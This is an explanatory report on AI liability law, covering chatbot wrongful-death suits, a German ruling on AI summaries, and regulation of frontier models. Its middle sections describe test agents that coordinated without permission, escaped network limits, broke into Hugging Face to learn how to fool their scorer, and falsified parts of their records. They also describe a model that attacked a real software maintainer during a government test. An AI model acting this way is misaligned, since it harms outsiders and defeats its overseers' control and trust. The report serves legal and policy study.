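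OpenAI replied in November 2025 that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had broken its terms of use, which required minors to have a parent's consent and forbade users to bypass its safeguards. The argument about the terms of use is fairly weak, because Adam was sixteen and OpenAI did not check his age or ask his parents for consent.

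A San Francisco judge agreed in February 2026 to coordinate the Raines' suit with eleven others, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). One trial judge now handles the preliminary questions for all the suits, so a single ruling could decide whether the families can use product liability law. More plaintiffs have since joined or applied to join. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in Lebanon, filed one of four new suits in October. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described OpenAI's liability as an open question.

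### Victims who never used the chatbot

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Two lawsuits allege that ChatGPT had fed his delusions, including a belief that she was spying on him. The bank that administers Adams's estate sued in a California state court, and Soelberg's estate sued in a federal court. OpenAI argued that the federal case was too similar to the state case to continue. Judge Richard Seeborg rejected that argument on 13 April 2026, The Answer San Diego reported in *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He doubted that the state case would resolve everything, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

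Adams was a third party who had not accepted OpenAI's terms of use, so OpenAI cannot accuse her of breaking them. But her estate must connect ChatGPT's replies to a killing that another person committed.

The same difficulty arises in suits over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people. One victim's widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI told the court that it could not have known what he intended and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October 2026 it asked for three such suits to be dismissed, arguing that a chatbot's maker is not liable when a criminal misuses factual information (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). That defence is strong if ChatGPT supplied only facts that anyone could find in a library, but it would be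 much weaker if the gunman had revealed his plan and ChatGPT had helped him improve it.

### Florida's action against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Attorney General James Uthmeier's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company of deceptive trade practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the community's health or safety. Uthmeier also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable because Altman allegedly chose which features went into ChatGPT.

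Much of the complaint concerns advertising. Altman promoted one model as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", and advertisements showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm without mentioning that it makes mistakes. Uthmeier contrasts these promotions with an international study that found errors in about 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news. To win on deception, the state has to show that OpenAI's claims were likely to mislead consumers, but not that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The nuisance claim is riskier, since some courts have refused to apply nuisance law to products. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court overturned a $465 million nuisance judgment against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson.

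A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Uthmeier then asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). If he succeeds, a single state judge will decide how OpenAI may develop models people use worldwide. Florida is also considering criminal charges (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*).

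Eight more states sued on 14 October, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Their complaints share long passages, but nine state courts will now consider much the same claims and may decide them differently.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict product liability applies only to products, so the companies say their chatbots are not products. In its California filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", according to the National Law Review. If the court agrees, families could still sue for negligence, which is harder to prove. The EU has settled the question with a new directive that counts software as a product.

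American courts have usually held that ideas are not products. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit ruled against two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court would not apply product liability to a book's contents, although it accepted that an aeronautical chart could be a product and suggested that software might be too.

In *Garcia*, Judge Conway took a middle course, treating Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The lack of an age check is clearly a matter of design and a character's opinions are not, but the line is hard to draw because a chatbot's design affects its users mainly through its words. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes Conway's reasoning that "these harmful interactions were only possible because of the alleged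 design defects". Almost any harmful reply could meet that description, so later courts will probably need a narrower test.

Even if a chatbot is a product, a plaintiff must show that it was defective. In California, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. OpenAI would then have to justify features such as ChatGPT's memory and friendly manner, and explain why it did not adopt a safer design.

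### Free speech and Section 230

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred Garcia's entire suit. The company cited earlier cases in which families had blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons & Dragons, Courthouse News reported. Courts have dismissed many such claims, partly because artists could hardly publish anything if they were liable for harm to the most vulnerable member of their audience.

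Cheddar reported that Conway was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech "at this stage". She did accept that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. FIRE called her analysis cursory. There is good reason to resist a rule that chatbot output is never speech, since a government could then forbid chatbots to criticise it.

But protected speech can still give rise to liability. A therapist's advice is speech, and a patient can sue over it. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government in *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. The comparison with a song is also weak, because Osbourne knew nothing about the person listening, while ChatGPT had months of Adam Raine's messages to draw on for each reply.

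Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online platforms from liability for "information provided by another information content provider". If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can generally sue the user but not Facebook. A chatbot company could argue that its model merely recombines text that other people wrote, in response to a user's prompt. But the statute treats anyone who helps create or develop information as a provider of it, and the model composes a new reply each time.

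VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, think Section 230 probably will not protect AI companies. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, says courts have already rejected Section 230 as a defence for chatbots, but the *Garcia* ruling did not depend on it. The defence should be strongest when a chatbot accurately quotes a web page and weakest when it gives personal advice that appears on no page.

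### Proving what caused a death

American courts have often treated suicide as a person's own act, for which nobody else is liable unless they could foresee it or had a special duty to prevent it. Plaintiffs must also show that the chatbot helped cause the death. In California, the defendant's conduct must have been a substantial factor in the harm, but not necessarily the only cause. A jury can also divide responsibility, as the Miami jury did between Tesla and the driver who had dropped his phone.

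ChatGPT has so many users that heavy use of it before a suicide could well be coincidence and proves little by itself. About 1.2 million people, or 0.15% of its users, expressed suicidal thoughts or plans to it in a given week, according to Wired figures repeated in *Raine v. OpenAI*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. That implies 800 million users. At the worldwide suicide rate of roughly 9 per 100,000 a year, about 72,000 people in a group of that size would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect.

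If ChatGPT raised or lowered the suicide rate among its users by even 1%, it would cause or prevent about 720 deaths a year. Lawsuits cannot show which effect it has, because the people a chatbot persuaded to seek help do not appear in court.

The best evidence in each case is the conversation. Families seldom have a record of what someone read or heard before a suicide, but a chatbot's logs can include both its replies and the person's reactions. The Raines cite replies that they say encouraged their son, while OpenAI cites replies that urged him to get help. A jury could believe both accounts and still find the design defective if the warnings did not stop the harmful replies.

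### The German ruling on Google's AI summaries

German judges have gone further than American ones in treating a company as the author of what its AI writes. Google's search engine shows AI Overviews, short summaries that a model writes from web pages. One falsely said that a publisher ran subscription scams under changing names, as Vetrugno (2026) recounts in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*. The publisher and a subsidiary sued, and a Munich court ruled for them on 28 May (LG München I, 2026).

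The court held that the summaries were Google's own content, so Google could not use the protection that EU law gives to companies that host or find other people's material. PPC Land describes three reasons in the written judgment. The summaries had their own wording, they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, and treating them as ordinary search results would have left the victims without a remedy.

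Google argued that users could check the information and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this because it regarded the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities" (translation quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). A company cannot make readers responsible for correcting its own false statements. The defence also would not have helped the publishers, third parties whose reputation suffered whenever a reader did not check and who could not make readers check.

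The judgment is an interim injunction that forbids Google from repeating the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It awards no damages. Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, and maintains that its summaries reflect what is already on the web.

Schneier, a security expert, supports the ruling but thinks it could be devastating for Google's summaries. He cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of them and calculates that, at five trillion searches a year, Google would produce 16,000 faulty summaries a second. That estimate is too high because not every search produces a summary. Most errors also harm nobody's reputation. Even so, a company that is liable for every defamatory sentence has a strong reason to leave out claims about people and businesses when its sources do not support them.

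### Safeguards that followed the lawsuits

Both companies made their chatbots safer for young people after families had sued:

| Date | Company | New safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character Technologies | Messages directing users to a suicide helpline |
| December 2024 | Character Technologies | A separate, more restricted model for teenagers |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls, with alerts if a teenager seems to be in acute distress |
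| November 2025 | Character Technologies | No open-ended chats for anyone under 18 |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | Software that estimates whether a user is a minor |

The lawsuits were probably not the only reason. Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a Senate committee in September 2025, and federal regulators began asking companies about chatbots and children that month. OpenAI had also acted without being sued when, in April 2025, it withdrew an update within a week because it was "overly supportive but disingenuous" (Lawdragon, 2026). Adam Raine died before that update came out, but his parents allege that earlier versions had a similar fault.

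Parental controls and helpline messages are familiar features that cost little compared with developing a model. The companies could have included them from the start, which helps the families' claim of negligence. Determining users' ages is harder, because a cautious system will treat some adults as children, and one that demands identity documents collects sensitive data about everybody. The Raines still want a court to order age verification, warnings about psychological dependency, and a refusal to discuss methods of self-harm. The eight states that sued in October say some of the existing guardrails are easy to get around.

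### Whether lawsuits discourage candour

AI executives have warned the public about their own technology more openly than executives in most industries do. VandeHei and Allen argue that plaintiffs will use these warnings to show that the companies foresaw the harm. They expect company lawyers to press executives to say less as a result, though they think candor is good for safety. The states that sued in October already cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving its AI agents and the company Hugging Face.

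In *Garcia*, Conway inferred from objections Google's employees raised in 2021 that Google could plausibly have known Character.AI was defective. The law professor Eric Goldman pointed out on his blog, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that a judge cannot consider at that stage what Google did to correct the problem. Google had listened to its employees and declined to release the chatbot, yet their objections helped keep the company in the lawsuit. Another company's lawyers might conclude that staff should not put such concerns in writing.

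AI companies can reply that their warnings and precautions show they took care. This argument is stronger if the precautions addressed the danger they warned about. A general statement that AI could be catastrophic is weak evidence that a company knew its chatbot might encourage a suicidal teenager. OpenAI made a much more specific acknowledgement in August 2025, when it said its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This would help a plaintiff who was later harmed in such a conversation, unless OpenAI had taken effective steps to address the problem by then.

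A company that avoids testing can be liable for negligence, because negligence depends on what it should have known. But punitive damages usually require proof that the company knew of the danger and went ahead, so avoiding tests can still save it money, especially if nobody outside can tell how little it tested.

The law gives some protection to companies that fix a problem. In federal court, plaintiffs cannot prove negligence or a product defect by citing a safeguard that the company added after the injury. California has a similar rule for negligence, but its supreme court decided in 1974 that the rule does not cover strict product liability. The families in San Francisco may therefore be able to cite OpenAI's parental controls as evidence that a safer design was possible.

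Florida's suit creates the opposite legal risk for OpenAI, because it seeks to penalise the company for assuring people that ChatGPT is safe. Admitting a danger helps injured plaintiffs and denying it may lead to a claim for deception, so a company's lawyers may advise it to say as little as possible. A legal duty to disclose known dangers would make that advice much riskier to follow.

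## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: outsiders harmed during a company's own tests

The chatbot lawsuits concern products already released, but in July 2026 models that OpenAI was still testing internally harmed outsiders. AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers and had nothing to do with the test. The agents also used other people's accounts at several online services.

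The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. Instead, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research.

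### What OpenAI decided, and when

OpenAI gives these dates in the technical report it published on 26 August:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and cases of forbidden internet access | Let the work continue |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
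| 5 July | A second alert led staff to evidence that agents had taken control of an internal system | Took the system offline and blocked the flaws it had found |
| 7 July | | Resumed the security tests |
| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
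| 19–20 July | A third alert led staff to connect the agents with Hugging Face | Stopped the test and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Confirmed publicly that its models were responsible |
| 23–29 July | | Shut down the research model and its relatives, finding one last active copy on 29 July |

*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a 64-day sequence of failures, counting up to the shutdown of the last copy of the model. OpenAI had stopped the security test by 20 July, 55 days after the first warning.

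Resuming the test on 7 July was probably the most important decision. By then staff knew that agents in the test had taken over an internal system. They had blocked the flaws they knew about, but they restarted within two days, before the company understood what the agents had been doing. OpenAI says the leaders of the July response did not know about the agents' messages or why they mattered. Yet according to its own report, staff had noticed the messages on 27 June, eight days before the second alert. As at Boeing, some employees had seen the warning signs, but the people making the decisions apparently had not. The report covers the restart in one sentence and does not identify who approved it.

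### Where the accounts differ

In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. The team discovered it only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of the breach about a week after it happened. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, but could not say which model was behind the attack when it disclosed the incident.

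The accounts also disagree about motive. OpenAI first said that the agents wanted the solutions to their test. METR found that within hours of making contact with one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. They expected an automated scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI accepted much of this in August and added that its version of the test did not include the check the agents were trying to evade, so the intrusion could not have improved their scores.

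OpenAI's early account of the damage was incomplete. On 28 July it said it had found no other activity of comparable severity or scale. According to Nguyen and colleagues, companies and researchers have since disclosed at least a dozen more security incidents involving OpenAI. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these include attacks on RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and on Australian government websites. The RubyGems attack took place in May, two months before the intrusion at Hugging Face.

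METR's review is the best outside evidence, but OpenAI set its limits. Three researchers spent six days at the company and read material dating almost entirely from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the earlier warnings in training, OpenAI's investigation or its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR says the report notes any omission important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledges that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of its drafting choices. About 7% of the agents' records METR evaluated contained small passages the agents had falsified, which could complicate the records' use as evidence in court.

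Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the agents were clearly told to leave other companies alone.

### What the victims lost and who paid

Hugging Face initially reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. OpenAI later reported a larger intrusion, in which agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied part of a private dataset into a public one. Nguyen and colleagues count more than 18 million developers who use the platform, so tampering with its public files could have harmed many more third parties.

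The work of responding to the attack was an externality of OpenAI's test. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected servers, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards, which could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, blocked the requests. Hugging Face instead ran a freely downloadable model on its own computers.

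As far as OpenAI could establish, the other victims lost less. In July it reported that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack. They also took control of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, although Modal said its platform was not compromised.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported in July that OpenAI had agreed to neither. TechSpot observed that releasing the records would probably reveal how OpenAI's systems behave with their safeguards loosened. OpenAI later gave METR about 1,300 transcripts. It also admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders access to its cybersecurity models, which helps Hugging Face but does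 not compensate it.

By early December 2026 Hugging Face had brought no public claim, and neither company had announced a payment. The incident also cost OpenAI millions, according to a headline in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI paused some research, rebuilt systems and hired the security firm CrowdStrike.

### The lawsuit and the official inquiries

The first lawsuit came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit that the agents had not attacked. It sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 September, and says it has the right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the incident. That right may be hard to establish, since LASST's losses are much less direct than Hugging Face's.

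LASST wants a court order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission, or causing its agents to do so. It does not ask for damages. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law and that making others bear the harm of its unsafe decisions is an unfair business practice, according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

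Nguyen and colleagues list most of the official inquiries. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes California's inquiry. Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports on the one in Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's for-profit restructuring a year earlier. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) covers the inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law.

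| Authority | Latest known step |
|---|---|
| US Senate subcommittee | Investigation by its chairman, Josh Hawley |
| Federal Trade Commission | Subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, confirmed in October |
| California attorney general | Investigation from September, subpoena announced on 1 October |
| Delaware Department of Justice | Subpoena, reported on 2 November |
| Alabama and Montana attorneys general | Separate investigations |
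| Florida attorney general | Request for an injunction in the state's existing suit |
| Coalition of state attorneys general | Joint inquiry |

By early December, none of these authorities had announced findings or a penalty. The incident also prompted a Senate hearing and a bill on AI liability.

### Whether the agents went "rogue"

Many early reports said an AI system had escaped its makers' control. In *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, Cameron (2026) wrote that the agent "ran amok during a security test". OpenAI prefers the word "misaligned", meaning that the models pursued aims their developers did not intend.

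OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns behind the attack: cheating for a better score, persisting with apparently impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe off-limits systems had become more common during the research model's training, which had reinforced them. It calls the incident a "warning shot" about agents that take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

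Nguyen and colleagues reject this description. They argue that a model has no independent intent, and that people at OpenAI set the goals, loosened the rules and kept the tests running after several alerts. They attribute the incident to ordinary failures of safeguards and management, for which a company can be held accountable. In their view, investigators who start by asking why the model misbehaved may end up building the company's defence for it. Cris Thomas, a security specialist quoted in Muncaster's *OpenAI* (2026), makes the same point: "the AI didn’t rent the servers, design the experiment, lower the guardrails".

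The two explanations are largely compatible. Misalignment may explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face, while management failures explain why they could and why nobody stopped them. OpenAI also decided how to train the agents, so its own findings about training support its critics. But the evidence suggests that the agents were at least difficult to control. OpenAI had blocked the flaws it knew about, yet the agents regained internet access on 8 July, the day after the tests resumed. Nguyen and colleagues therefore go too far when they say there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled.

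The choice of words matters in court because liability often depends on what the defendant knew or should have known. If jurors see the intrusion as the unforeseeable act of a rogue machine, they are less likely to find negligence. That description also helps OpenAI defend against a charge of computer crime. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, says in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking law requires a person to act knowingly, and that OpenAI might not have intended to attack Hugging Face. LASST tries to meet this requirement by alleging that employees either knew about the access or were wilfully blind to it.

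If jurors instead see a series of management decisions, the alerts become evidence that OpenAI should have expected trouble. Suppose a two-week pause in July would have cost OpenAI $1 million, and an intrusion would do $100 million of harm, which is the amount Delangue demanded, not a measured loss. Under the Hand formula, resuming without the pause was negligent if the pause would have reduced the chance of an intrusion by more than one percentage point. After the takeover of an internal system, it would be hard to argue that the reduction was smaller.

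The evidence of negligence is therefore strong. Recklessness is harder to prove, because it depends on what the people who restarted the tests knew about the earlier warnings. Hugging Face might have trouble recovering its costs, since American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss.

Under a 2025 California law, AB 316, a defendant cannot escape liability by arguing that its AI acted on its own. A plaintiff must still prove the rest of the claim, including any knowledge or carelessness that the law requires. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and failed to rein them in, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

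A company could also hurt itself by calling its agents rogue. If a developer runs agents that it knows may evade its controls, its conduct is closer to the dangerous activities for which courts impose strict liability. The defence will probably also weaken with each incident. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI publicly described July's events as a warning, so it would have difficulty claiming in court that a similar attack was unexpected.

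### The British government's test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar failure in the same month. It was testing the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and safeguards against cyberattacks off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted.

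When the institute replayed the scenario, the model did not attack less often after being told that its target was a real person unconnected with the test. When asked separately, the model often described such an attack as harmful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". If the project had suffered damage, its maintainer could have sought compensation from both the developer that trained the model and the institute that gave it internet access without the usual safeguards.

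### Why rules triggered by release miss this harm

A rule requiring a safety review before public release would not have covered OpenAI's research model, because the company never planned to release it. On 28 July, OpenAI said publicly that no model planned for upcoming release had helped exploit Hugging Face. That may have reassured future customers, but Hugging Face had already been harmed.

GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product, so a release review could have covered it. Such a review would normally examine the version customers use, with its safeguards working. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have recognised the July activity as unsafe, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running without them.

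Liability rules can have the same gap. Strict product liability generally applies to products that a company has put on the market, and OpenAI had not sold the research model. Negligence and computer-crime law don't require a sale, but they usually apply only after the damage, and the victim first has to find out who caused it. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. A smaller company might never have detected the attack or traced it to its source.

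Developers have a good reason to run such tests. If OpenAI never measured what its models can do without safeguards, it would have to guess how strong the safeguards should be at release. A rule that applied only at release could encourage more of this testing without making it safer. But developers can run these tests without exposing other companies to attack. On 20 July OpenAI cut off all outbound network access from the research environment, at least temporarily, and removed the system that the agents had exploited. It could have taken both steps before restarting the tests on 7 July, though testing would have been slower and less convenient.

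A rule could instead take effect when a developer trains a model with dangerous abilities or starts using one internally. It could require secure test environments, someone with the authority to stop a test, and insurance covering harm to outsiders. Congress closed a similar gap in American drug law after thalidomide by giving the FDA more control over human trials. Internal AI tests are harder to supervise because a regulator may not know they are happening. A duty to report incidents would help only if it covered warnings like those of June and early July, which came before anyone outside the company had noticed any harm.

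## Audits, licences and power to block releases of frontier AI

As of early December 2026, no American statute requires a company to get approval before releasing a frontier AI model. Existing state laws mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. European Union officials can order a model off the market, but they do not approve models before release. Congress is considering stricter bills, but all of them need a way to decide whether a model is safe enough, and nobody has worked one out yet.

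### What the law requires now

| Law | Applies from | Independent audits | Can an authority stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | None | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | None | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Yearly from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025 | None | Yes, since August 2026, but developers need no prior approval |
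| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | For a few uses | Yes, if a system breaks the rules |

California's law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. They must also summarise for the state the risks from using their models internally. Every covered developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who raise concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

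New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois has similar rules and is the first state to also require annual independent audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

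In California, the developer writes its own framework, and the state can punish it for breaking the promises it makes there. A company can therefore comply with the law by promising little and keeping those promises.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Act presumes a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's threshold is ten times as high. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the dangers they find, guard against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the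 model can stay on sale until the Commission acts.

High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring and law enforcement. Their developers will need to manage risks, keep detailed records, allow human oversight and show that the system conforms to the Act. These duties were due in August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Most developers will certify their own systems. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites legal scholars who consider this a serious weakness.

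### The Senate talks and the voluntary accord

After the AI incidents of summer 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated a bill on catastrophic risks. It would have given developers a duty of care to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the government could have blocked models it judged unsafe, and companies could have challenged those decisions in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary could also have demanded proof of reasonable precautions.

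Negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, which a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports and Public Citizen opposed. In a letter of 16 September, the coalition asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government and independent evaluations before companies use models internally (ARI, 2026). By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said his committee could not take up a bill before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

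That same day President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord. Each company agreed to adopt internal controls, hire an external auditor and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it and still opposed federal legislation (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The text does allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

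*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the first deadlines, which the companies agreed on in December. By 31 December each company must form a safety monitoring team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold the first board reviews by the same date.

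The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord's controls are supposed to monitor "critical areas", which the parties have not fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report. An auditor who finds a serious problem can tell the board, but the accord gives nobody outside the company the power to act on it.

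*US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the White House had earlier ruled out compulsory licensing in an executive order of June 2026. Mills also reports that the Commerce Department required export licences for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models that month, after researchers got past their safeguards. Export controls can keep a model from foreign users, but they were not written to protect people in the country where the developer releases it.

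### The bills before Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme, with penalties of at least $1 million a day for violations. It sets no pass mark for the tests. A House bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

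Three broader proposals were on the table by early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican in the House | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
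| Power over releases | Binding federal standards, and the commerce secretary can block a model | Developers need a licence before release | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal standards |

If developers need a licence, a model stays off the market until the regulator is satisfied that it is safe. A similar rule kept thalidomide off the American market before anyone at the FDA knew that it harmed embryos. If officials only have a power to block releases, a model goes on sale unless they can justify stopping it. Evidence about AI models is usually weak, so the choice between a licence and a power to block could decide whether many models are released.

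The SAFE AI Act would also cover models that a company uses only internally, and would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre limit how fast developers increase their models' abilities. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but note that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

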